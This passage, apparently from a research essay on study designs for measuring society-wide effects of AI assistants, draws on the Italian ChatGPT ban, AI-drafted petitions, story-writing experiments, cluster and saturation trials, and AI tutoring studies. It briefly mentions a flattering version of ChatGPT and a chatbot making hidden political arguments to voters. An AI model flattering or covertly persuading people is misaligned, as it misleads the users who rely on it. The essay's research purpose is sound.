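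This reply is convincing for old problems, whose answers are already in the archive, but less so for software released this year, because fewer people are writing public answers about it. Models can also learn from manuals and source code, though whether these are enough is an open question, according to KIberblick. In 2024, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warned that models might limit their own future abilities by displacing the writing they learn from. Models have since become much better at programming even as posting on the site has dwindled, so any such limit has not been severe so far. They also worried that companies with popular chatbots would privately own the questions and feedback that used to be public, which could happen even if models don't get worse.

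Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar model the more pessimistic case mathematically, and Kallel (2026) summarizes and criticizes their work in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*. In their model, people who work something out for themselves solve their own problem and also add a little to what everybody knows. An AI assistant can solve the problem without adding to that shared knowledge. If people readily stop making the effort, shared knowledge can shrink until everyone is worse off, and beyond some point, making the assistant more accurate increases the harm.

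Kallel accepts that the harm is credible but argues that collapse is not inevitable. He or she recommends better ways of collecting knowledge that people have checked. Stack Overflow is trying something similar with a service where AI agents share and verify solutions. If agents publish what they learn, the 30 people in the example could save their five hours.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

In spring 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after the country's data protection authority objected to how it handled personal data. The ban came suddenly, and neighbouring countries kept access. Several studies used the ban to see what happened to programmers on GitHub, where they store and publish code.

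*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that developers affiliated with an organization were about 50% less likely to release a version of their software in the first two business days. Their total activity did not change, and their releases soon returned to normal. Unaffiliated developers showed no systematic effect. Since releases recovered so quickly, many affiliated developers may have postponed a release by a few days instead of abandoning it.

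Later studies found less dramatic and less consistent effects. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) found that the ban had no systematic effect on the overall output of experienced developers, though they did slightly less routine work such as debugging. Less experienced developers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days of the ban, perhaps because an early chatbot had been slowing them down on tasks it could not do. *Beyond Code* (2025) found that the output of open-source developers fell by 6.4% during the ban and returned to its earlier level afterwards.

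The 6.4% drop is surprisingly large for a model of that time. If a fifth of Italian developers had been using ChatGPT and all of them lost it, those users' output would have had to fall by about a third to lower the average that much. The effect could be real if more people used it, or if losing it also slowed their colleagues. But the studies disagree, so it is safer to conclude that the ban caused some disruption of uncertain size.

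Both of the earlier papers also report signs that many Italians quickly got around the ban by using VPNs or Tor, a network that disguises where a user is. This makes the rapid recovery hard to interpret. Developers may have returned to normal because they did not need ChatGPT or because they had regained access to it.

Even if nobody had evaded the ban, researchers could have learned little from it about the long-run effects of AI. Four weeks is too short for a company to hire the junior staff it had decided to do without, or for a website to rebuild a community of volunteers, and nobody had much reason to make such changes when the ban might end at any time. Italians also continued to use software and read websites from countries where ChatGPT was available. Although the ban covered a whole country, researchers could use it to detect only effects that appear within days and stay within national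 borders.

The earlier ban also tested the effect of quitting on people who had used ChatGPT for at most four months and still remembered how to work without it. A ban today would probably be far more disruptive, because many programmers have organized their work around AI. The disruption would show how much they now depend on AI, which could be a lot even if adopting it had brought them only a small benefit.

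### AI-written petitions

A gap in access can be more informative when the tool is built for one task. In 2023, Change.org, the largest site for online petitions, introduced a button that drafts a petition from a short description of a cause. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, used the eleven weeks from October to December 2023 when everyone in the United States, Britain and Canada had the tool but no one in Australia did yet. Over half of the petitions written with access to the tool in those weeks appear to have been AI-generated.

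| Outcome | Before the tool | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Median length | 110 words | +54 words |
| Reading level | US grade 8 | +1.5 grades |
| Similarity between petitions (−1 to 1) | 0.24 | +0.056 |
| Petitions with a comment within 30 days | About 35% | −2.5 points (−6.4 to +1.3) |

The researchers measured similarity by using an AI model to turn each petition into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculating how closely the lists matched. Petitions became 23% more alike on this measure. In their titles, the verbs "implement" and "establish" became more common relative to "stop" and "let".

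Independent raters found petitions written with access to the tool better written and more persuasive, but these petitions were no more likely to attract a comment or reach ten signatures. The confidence interval for comments excludes an improvement of more than about 1.3 percentage points but includes a substantial decline, so the evidence that the tool did not help much is stronger than the evidence that it did harm.

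Corpus and colleagues propose three explanations. The tool may improve the wording without adding the local knowledge that makes a cause convincing. Readers may distrust text that sounds like AI, though the site did not tell them that petitions might be AI-written. Or people may feel less attached to a petition they barely wrote and share it less with their friends. The researchers could not test these explanations directly, but the number of people writing petitions stayed about the same, so an influx of weaker writers is unlikely to be the reason.

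Petitions may also compete for a limited number of comments, as applicants compete for jobs. If so, the tool would help one writer at the expense of others and could not help all writers at once. After the launch, the quality of a petition's writing became a weaker predictor of its success, and sometimes a negative one, as tailored letters lost their value on Freelancer.com. But the same pattern would appear if readers had begun to distrust polished writing.

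Change.org may have the data to tell these explanations apart. It ran A/B tests of the tool for 26 weeks before the full launch, a period the researchers had to exclude because they did not know who had access. Comparing users within the same country would estimate the tool's individual effect. If that effect were positive, competition for attention would become a likely reason for the lack of overall improvement. The company was still changing the tool's instructions during the tests, so the comparison would be imperfect.

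The study also followed 4,611 people who wrote more than one petition. Among those who gained access to the tool between petitions, the odds of getting a comment were 25% lower for the second petition than for the first. The odds also fell among people who had access both times (by 34%) and among those who never had it (by an estimated 18%). Second petitions seem to do worse in general, and the differences between the groups are too uncertain to show that the tool lowered the odds.

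The three assumptions hold up fairly well here. Trends in Australia and the other countries were similar before the launch, and people in all of them could use ChatGPT to write petitions. The assumption that nothing else changed is harder to check. Australia held a national referendum on an Indigenous advisory body on 14 October 2023, two weeks into the comparison, which could have affected what Australians petitioned about. A second analysis that added New Zealand and India to the comparison group gave consistent results, which makes the referendum a less likely explanation.

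### Better stories that resemble each other

The petition study found greater similarity by comparing countries. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) also found this, in an experiment that randomized individuals. The researchers asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and others could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing about the AI.

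Stories by writers who were offered five AI-generated ideas scored 8% higher for novelty and 9% higher for usefulness than stories by people who worked alone. The usefulness score included how likely a publisher would be to develop the story into a book. The least creative writers gained most. But stories in both AI groups were more similar to others in their group, by about a tenth of the range of similarity scores among stories written without AI. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better with AI but readers as a whole get a narrower range of stories.

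An individual trial could detect this collective effect because diversity is a property of a set of stories, which the researchers could calculate separately for each group. The writers did not see each other's work, so one person's access to AI could not change another person's story. The group of about 100 writers with AI could therefore stand in for a small population where everyone has it, and the group without AI for one where nobody does. If the researchers had only averaged the ratings of individual stories, they would have found the benefit but not the loss of diversity.

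The size of the effect probably depends on the tool and how people use it. All the writers got their ideas from the same 2023 model. People who use several models, or ask for stranger ideas, might produce more varied work. *Creativity beyond the isolated mind*, a 2026 article on creativity research, argues that the effects of AI vary with the user's expertise, the task and how much the user relies on the model's output. The petition study shows that writing can also become more similar on a real website, where people choose their own causes.

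The experiment ended once people had rated the stories, so nobody could react to how similar the stories were. Publishers might start rejecting stories with the same twist, and writers might learn to avoid the first idea a chatbot gives them. Both reactions would restore some variety, but only after many people had begun to use AI. By then, it would be hard to find a group of writers who don't use it.

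## Which designs could attribute population-level effects to AI assistants

The nine cases compared different people, places and periods. Each comparison captured only part of a population-level effect. The table gives the main comparison in each case.

| What differed | For whom | For how long | Captured | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A voting message on Facebook | 61 million US users | One day | Effects on users and their close friends on the site | Effects on people outside Facebook |
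| Feeds, ads or access on Facebook and Instagram | Tens of thousands of volunteers per trial | Five weeks to three months | Effects of changing one person's feed or account | Friends' feeds, the supply of news, years of earlier use |
| X's feed algorithm | 4,965 US users | Seven weeks | Effects on a user, including some that outlast the algorithm | Effects on journalists, politicians and non-users |
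| Facebook's arrival on campus | Students at US colleges | Up to two and a half years | Effects of a student's own use and of other students' use | Changes that reached every college |
| A tool that writes cover letters | Freelancers on paid plans | About five months | Gains to workers with the tool, and the falling value of tailored letters | Whether employers hired worse workers |
| Exposure to AI at work | Millions of US employees and 25,000 Danish ones | Two to three and a half years | Gaps between more and less exposed workers | Effects on all workers at once |
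| Hidden political arguments from a chatbot | 3,160 US voters | Eight weeks | Effects on one person's opinions | Rival campaigns, conversations between voters, the news |
| Access to AI assistants | 625 ChatGPT users | Two weeks | Average change in a user's loneliness | Rare crises, and effects on people whom users stop asking for help |
| Availability of ChatGPT | Stack Overflow and four similar sites | Six months | The fall in public posts as programmers switched | What later readers lost |

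Four separate problems caused the gaps in the last column. Spillovers pass from one person to another, as when friends show posts to a teenager who has quit social media. Equilibrium effects arise only when enough people change their behavior to make employers, publishers or rival campaigns adjust. A trial with a few thousand participants rarely triggers them, but the cover-letter tool reached enough applicants on Freelancer.com for employers to react.

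Short trials miss slow effects, and quitting may not undo years of use. Having a whole school quit would not solve this, since past use could still affect every pupil. A study can also be too small to detect a harm, or it can measure the wrong thing, as OpenAI did when it checked whether users liked the flattering version of ChatGPT.

Each remedy makes another problem worse. Larger groups contain more of the spillovers but leave fewer groups to compare, which reduces statistical power. A longer trial gives slow effects time to appear, but it also gives the control group time to start using AI.

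### Assigning whole towns

A cluster-randomized trial randomly assigns whole groups, such as schools or towns, instead of individuals. If researchers could give every adult in some towns an AI assistant while nobody in the other towns had one, the difference between the towns would include the effects of a resident's own use, her neighbours' use, and any changes in local shops, schools and employers.

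The price is a large loss of information. People in the same town share employers, schools and local news, so their answers resemble each other, and each extra resident tells researchers less than a stranger from elsewhere would. Statisticians measure this resemblance with the intracluster correlation, ρ, which is the share of all the variation in an outcome that lies between towns. If researchers measure m people in each town, the sample is worth less by a factor called the design effect:

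design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

If differences between towns make up only 1% of the variation (ρ = 0.01), the design effect for a town of 10,000 people is 1 + 9,999 × 0.01, or about 101. The town therefore provides about as much information as 99 independent people.

| People measured per town | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent people |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.5 | 34 |
| 200 | 3.0 | 67 |
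| 1,000 | 11.0 | 91 |
| 10,000 | 101.0 | 99 |

A town can never provide more statistical information than 1/ρ independent people, which is 100 here, however many residents the researchers measure. To detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations with the usual 80% power, a trial needs about 1,570 independent people in each group. That takes 16 towns per group if the researchers measure all 10,000 residents of each town, or 24 if they measure only 200. Adding towns is therefore much cheaper than surveying more people in each, but the treatment still has to reach everyone in the town, which is usually the expensive part.

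These numbers are sensitive to ρ. If ρ is 0.05, each town provides at most as much information as 20 independently sampled people, and the trial needs about 79 towns per group. Surveying each town both before and after the trial helps, because researchers can then subtract lasting differences between towns.

The same limit applies to countries. With ρ = 0.01, a country of 60 million people provides no more information than 100 independent people. With only one country that has the technology and one that does not, researchers cannot tell from the two outcomes how much countries differ for other reasons. The comparisons of whole countries and websites therefore had to assume that the groups being compared would have followed similar trends without AI.

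### Influence from outside the cluster

Even a large cluster trial captures only the effects that stay inside the clusters. Let f be the fraction of the people who influence someone who belong to her own cluster, and suppose half of all clusters get the tool. A person in a treated cluster then lives among a share f + (1 − f)/2 of users, and a person in a control cluster among (1 − f)/2. The two shares differ by f, so in the a + b + c model the trial measures:

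b + f × c

When f is 0, this is the individual effect, and when f is 1, it is the population-level effect. In the earlier example of AI-written text filling the web, b was 0 and c was −2. If people mostly relied on local websites and f were 0.8, a trial of towns would measure a loss of 1.6 points. But people everywhere read the same websites, so f is close to 0 and the trial would measure almost no loss, however many towns took part.

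Researchers can raise f by choosing better clusters. In graph cluster randomization, they divide a social network's users into groups with many ties inside and few between them, then assign everyone in a group to the same condition. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that social media companies have long used this method to test their own products. Yet the industry's joint studies with academics on societal effects randomized individuals. Other researchers have randomized communities on Reddit and whole municipalities.

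This works poorly if everyone has friends in many different circles, because no division then keeps most ties inside a group. Companies that run AI assistants also mostly lack a list of who influences whom, so they would have to use households, schools or workplaces as clusters.

Felton suggests that if close friends have the most influence, assigning small friend groups might work almost as well as a much larger intervention. He also says cluster trials could help study widespread access to generative AI. But people may leave the trial, and many may ignore their assignment. In the 2026 trial he cites, only about a third of the other group members deactivated their accounts. Felton notes that when compliance is that low, researchers can at best calculate a range for the effect that full participation would have on those who comply.

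### Varying the share of job seekers treated

A cluster trial that treats everyone or no one in each group measures the total effect but cannot separate the direct effect on treated people from spillovers onto others. A saturation design can, because it varies the share of people treated across groups. Crépon and colleagues used this design in 235 local labour markets in France to study a job placement programme for young graduates who had been looking for stable work for at least six months. They randomly set the share of eligible job seekers to assign to the programme in each market at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, then randomly chose the individuals.

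This creates three groups: people assigned to the programme, people left out in areas where others were assigned, and people in areas with no programme. According to J-PAL, a research network that runs randomized evaluations, job seekers assigned to the programme were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a long-term job after eight months than those left out in the same areas. But those left out were 2.1 points less likely to have one than job seekers in areas with no programme.

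| Eligible job seekers | Long-term employment, compared with areas without the programme |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the programme | +0.4 points |
| Left out, in areas where others were assigned | −2.1 points |

In an ordinary trial, researchers would have found only the 2.5-point gap between the two rows and counted all of it as a benefit, although most of it was a loss to the people left out. The gap itself had disappeared after a year.

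The loss is less certain than the gap, since it is statistically significant only at the 10% level. It also looks rather large. If the programme merely reshuffled a fixed number of jobs among these graduates, assigning a share s of them would make the others lose 2.5 × s points. With equally sized areas spread evenly over the five shares, the average unassigned graduate would live in an area where about 42% were assigned, and would lose about one point. The estimated loss is twice that, though chance could explain the difference.

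Displacement should also grow as more people get help. Crépon and colleagues did not find this pattern, but they think they may have lacked the statistical power to detect it. Dividing 235 markets among five treatment shares leaves only about 47 for each. This is the main weakness of saturation designs, since researchers can detect thresholds and other nonlinear effects only if they can distinguish the effects of different shares.

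The evidence of displacement is stronger where theory predicts it, in the most competitive job markets. According to J-PAL, people in those markets who were left out of the programme were 7.7 percentage points less likely to have long-term work than those in areas without it. Older or less educated workers who wanted the same jobs may also have lost out, but the researchers had no data on them.

A similar trial could vary the share of job seekers in each local market who get an AI application tool. The trial would work best for jobs that people seek close to home, because local markets are the wrong clusters when applicants compete for remote work across the whole country.

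Equilibrium effects can also be positive. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment that randomized 653 Kenyan villages and gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households. The money amounted to over 15% of local GDP. Households that received nothing also gained, as did local firms, and prices hardly rose. The estimated local multiplier was 2.5, meaning that each dollar added about $2.50 to the local economy. A trial that compared recipients with their neighbours would have understated the benefit.

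The Kenyan study shows that researchers can randomize something large enough to change an economy. The design worked because the transfers were large relative to the villages' income and many of the effects stayed nearby. Giving an assistant to every firm in a district might be a large enough change, but if those firms sold software or writing to customers all over the world, too many of the effects would occur outside the district.

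### Tutoring trials that assign whole classes

Education has the most group-level experiments with AI so far, because schools already sort people into groups. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) randomized grades within 18 middle schools in Tennessee. In each school, one or two of the three grades used the practice website Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, during remedial mathematics sessions. The other grades kept their usual remedial lessons. This produced 28 treated and 25 control clusters over two school years.

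Students in the treated grades gained about 0.06 standard deviations in mathematics over a school year, and about 0.08 in the second year. The gains were similar to those from Khan Academy without an AI tutor. The median student messaged Khanmigo on only a third of the days she practised, and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which she made a mistake. The trial therefore measures the effect of the whole programme, and most of the benefit probably came from more structured practice. A third set of grades, with Khan Academy but no tutor, would have isolated the AI's effect.

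Grades in the same school also share corridors, staff and families, so treating one grade could affect another. Oreopoulos and Low looked for such spillovers and found none, but say their design had limited power to detect them. They dropped one school because its staff moved students between grades, violating the random assignment.

In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 students and 30 instructors at the University of Maryland. Their main comparison was between sections of the same course (separate classes with the same syllabus). Sections with an AI tutor had final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower and participation in the course's online system 0.90 standard deviations lower. Across all courses, grades were 0.29 standard deviations lower, which was not significant at the 5% level.

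If students ask the AI tutor instead of posting in a class forum, their classmates lose the answers, much as programmers do when fewer people post on Stack Overflow. Comparing sections that have the tutor with sections that don't would capture this loss, while a trial that gave the tutor to half of each class would miss it because the loss affects both halves.

Another university trial found the opposite. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) compared how much results in treatment and control classes had changed from earlier ones. Learning rose by 0.32 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59) in classes where instructors had designed their own ways of using AI. The researchers measured learning mostly with supervised pen-and-paper exams and did not grade on a curve, which can hide a change that affects a whole class.

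The two university results are too far apart for chance alone to explain easily. The tools, courses and outcomes all differed, so AI tutoring probably doesn't have a single effect. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a similar contrast between two studies that share a researcher. One suggested that a little AI-powered practice might help struggling middle schoolers, while the other found that an AI assistant hurt college students' grades.

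Instructors cannot determine AI's effect on students by comparing their experiences, because each instructor's choices about AI depend on that person, the institution and the course, as Bartanen (2026) observes in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement*. Randomly assigning AI use removes this dependence, but in all of these trials, students in the control group could still use ChatGPT at home. The trials also do not measure effects outside the classroom. For example, if AI tutors raised every student's marks, universities might raise their entry requirements, and employers might stop trusting grades.

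### What makes AI harder to randomize

A company can withhold its own assistant from a town, but residents can use a rival's. In practice, researchers can often only encourage use, for example by paying for subscriptions. Suppose 60% of people in the control towns already use an assistant, and free subscriptions raise this to 80% in the treatment towns. The two groups then differ by only 20 percentage points. If the effects are proportional to use, the trial measures a fifth of the population-level effect and needs 25 times as many towns to detect it, so the earlier trial would grow from 16 towns per group to about 400.

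Researchers could instead take assistants away from whole groups. This creates a bigger difference in use, but it measures the effect of quitting on people who may have forgotten how they worked before. As adoption spreads, this problem gets worse and fewer places remain where researchers can study people starting to use AI.

Models also change during a study. On 29 January 2026, near the end of the Tennessee trial, Khan Academy made its tutor open automatically instead of on a click. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how much students used it, but a different update might have changed usage. A company could freeze one version for the length of a trial, but the results would then describe a product that nobody else was using by the end. Researchers can instead define the treatment as access to whatever model is current, and record each version. The results would be closer to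 what people experience, but harder to apply to next year's model.

Parikh and colleagues point out that a new safety filter or regulation can act as a natural experiment. This works if the change reaches some people before others. If a company updates the model for everyone on the same day, researchers can only compare outcomes before and after the update.

In experiments on online platforms, some accounts may be run by AI agents. An ordinary analysis would average their responses with those of humans. *Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human–AI Systems* (Overman, Shirani and Bayati, 2026) proposes a way to estimate the effect on humans without knowing which accounts are human.

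The method starts with a probability that each account is human, which might come from a bot detector. Suppose a treatment raises activity by 5 points for humans and 1 point for agents. The average rise is then 4.6 points in a large group of accounts that is 90% human, and 3 points in one that is half human. A line through those two results reaches 5 points at 100% human, so the researchers recover the human effect from the group averages alone.

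This simple example covers only direct effects. To include spillovers, Overman and colleagues also track each group's average over time and fit equations in which today's outcomes depend on everyone's treatment and on yesterday's outcomes. They then use the equations to calculate how outcomes for humans would differ between giving every account the treatment and giving it to none. That difference is a population-level effect, at least within one platform.

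The method needs accurate probabilities and assumes a particular form for how accounts influence each other. It recovered the right answer on a simulated platform where language models played both the humans and the agents, but a real platform could violate the assumptions in ways a simulation built to match them would not. People also influence each other offline, which the platform cannot record.

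### Matching the design to the harm

No single design suits every harm. The table lists the harms in order, from those that researchers can most credibly attribute to AI to those that they can attribute only with the strongest assumptions.

| Harm | Best available design | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Common harms to users themselves, such as loneliness | Trials of individuals that last for months and include new users | Few people are still new to AI |
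| Harms that pass between friends, classmates or colleagues | Trials that assign friend groups, schools or workplaces | Low compliance and ties outside the group |
| Losses to people competing for jobs or attention | Saturation trials across separate markets | Many markets overlap |
| Rare harms to users, such as psychosis | Health records linked to records of use | Ill people may use AI differently |
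| Changes in what publishers, employers or websites produce | Releases in random order across regions or languages | Few regions, and effects that cross borders |
| Slow changes in trust or social norms | Surveys over many years in many countries | Almost everything else changes too |

Rare harms rank below competition because they would need such large trials, as the calculations for psychosis showed. Competition ranks fairly high because saturation trials have already worked for jobs. A platform like Freelancer.com could give an AI tool to a different share of applicants in each job category, if few workers moved between categories. Where that isn't possible, researchers can use a structural model instead, but they would have to make assumptions about how people behave.

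For studying changes in what publishers produce, language may be a better boundary between comparison groups than geography. A Finnish-language newspaper competes for readers of Finnish wherever they live, and an AI feature that works only in Finnish changes little for readers of Portuguese. But few languages have enough speakers, and those that do differ in many other ways.

The last row is the least satisfying. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest convergent cross mapping, a method ecologists have used to study predators and prey. If one thing influences another, the history of the second should contain traces of the first, which the method tries to recover. It could help with feedback between people's preferences and an algorithm's recommendations, where platforms record both in detail. Trust in institutions would be much harder to study this way, because surveys measure it only occasionally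 and the AI models keep changing.

### Staged regional releases

Companies often launch a feature in some places before others. If they chose the order at random, each launch would become a cluster trial at little extra cost. Facebook's spread across colleges began with elite universities, and a random order would have avoided the dispute over it.

The design effect limits what such a release can detect. With ρ = 0.01, each of the 50 US states provides at most as much information as 100 independent people, even if researchers survey a million residents in each. A trial that gave a feature to 25 random states first could detect an effect of about 0.08 standard deviations, roughly the size of the estimated effect of Facebook's arrival on students' mental health. But if the feature increased use by only 20 percentage points, the trial could detect the effect of universal use only if that effect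 were at least about 0.4 standard deviations. Surveys from before the launch would make smaller effects detectable in both cases.

A staged release also provides a comparison group only until the last state gets the feature, so a one-year release would not detect a harm that takes three years to develop. Rivals may copy the feature within weeks and offer it to people in the states that are still waiting.

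If the feature is useful, delaying it means people in the later states go without it for longer and the company loses income, but if it is harmful, the delay protects them. A random launch order is easiest to defend when nobody knows whether the feature is useful or harmful and the company could not launch everywhere at once anyway.

Random staging seems worthwhile for major features that a company controls and that plausibly affect non-users, such as an agent that applies for jobs on a user's behalf. The outcomes should be fixed in advance and should include what happens to people without the feature. Random staging would reveal very little about AI assistants as a whole, since every state already has them.

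### Access to company records

To analyse a staged release, independent researchers would need a log of model versions, launch dates and places, the share of people using each feature, and the results of the company's own tests. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point to the European Union's Digital Services Act, which gives researchers a way to obtain platform data, as a step towards this kind of access.

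For cluster trials, usage records need not identify anyone, because researchers can compare each town's average use with its average outcome. The privacy objection is therefore much weaker than it is for the individual chat logs or medical records that researchers would need to study rare harms.

Researchers would also have to combine usage records with surveys or public records that include non-users. A company that decides what to share can steer the research, as the independent observer of the 2020 election studies found. A full change log would have revealed the emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm early.

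A say in what the company randomizes would be even more valuable to researchers than access to records. With records alone, they have to wait for a useful accident. Outsiders can pay individual users to switch feeds, as in the experiment on X, but they cannot change what a whole region sees.

### Combining imperfect studies

Since every design leaves something out, Bak-Coleman and colleagues and Felton recommend triangulation, or combining evidence from methods that could go wrong in different ways. Suppose each of two studies has a 30% chance of finding a harm that is not there. The chance that both do so is 9% if their errors are unrelated, but it could be as high as 30% if they share a flaw. At 30%, the second study adds nothing. Felton therefore warns against just adding more studies with the same weakness. For example, more one-time surveys would not show whether chatbots make people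 lonely or lonely people turn to chatbots.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues give an example from misinformation research. Experiments suggested that community notes, which are fact-checks written by ordinary users and attached to posts, were effective, and the effect on people who saw a note was real. But a model of how posts spread, fitted to data from the 2020 US election, predicted that the notes would barely change what people saw, because influential accounts could reach large audiences before a note appeared. Observational studies then confirmed that the notes came too slowly to reduce engagement much.

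Triangulation has no formula for weighing one study against another, and Felton leaves open how researchers should do it. Someone who already believes that chatbots damage society can count the alarming studies and explain away the rest. Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect trials of social media to err towards zero, and this expectation makes unwelcome results easier to dismiss. If researchers can blame every null result on that bias, no trial could count against their belief in harm. People who think chatbots are harmless can likewise blame every worrying trend on confounding.

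Researchers can limit this freedom by writing down what each explanation predicts before they see the results. For an AI tool that helps people apply for jobs, the predictions might be:

| If the tool… | Users compared with non-users | Non-users where many others have the tool | Total hires in regions that get it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creates jobs | Do better | Do no worse | Rise |
| Reshuffles existing jobs | Do better | Do worse | Stay the same |
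| Has no effect | Do the same | Do no worse | Stay the same |

An ordinary trial supplies only the first column of results, which cannot distinguish new jobs from reshuffled ones. The other two columns can, under different assumptions. A team that had published this table could not later present a rise in total hires as evidence of displacement. The team would also have to state how large a change counts as a rise, since a small study could find that hires "stay the same" regardless of the true effect.

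Written predictions do not help when every available study misses the same effect. If AI changes the news that the whole world reads, then trials of individuals, schools and towns all compare people who read that news with others who read it too. Ten such trials could all find no effect and still provide almost no evidence about whether the change in the news affected people.
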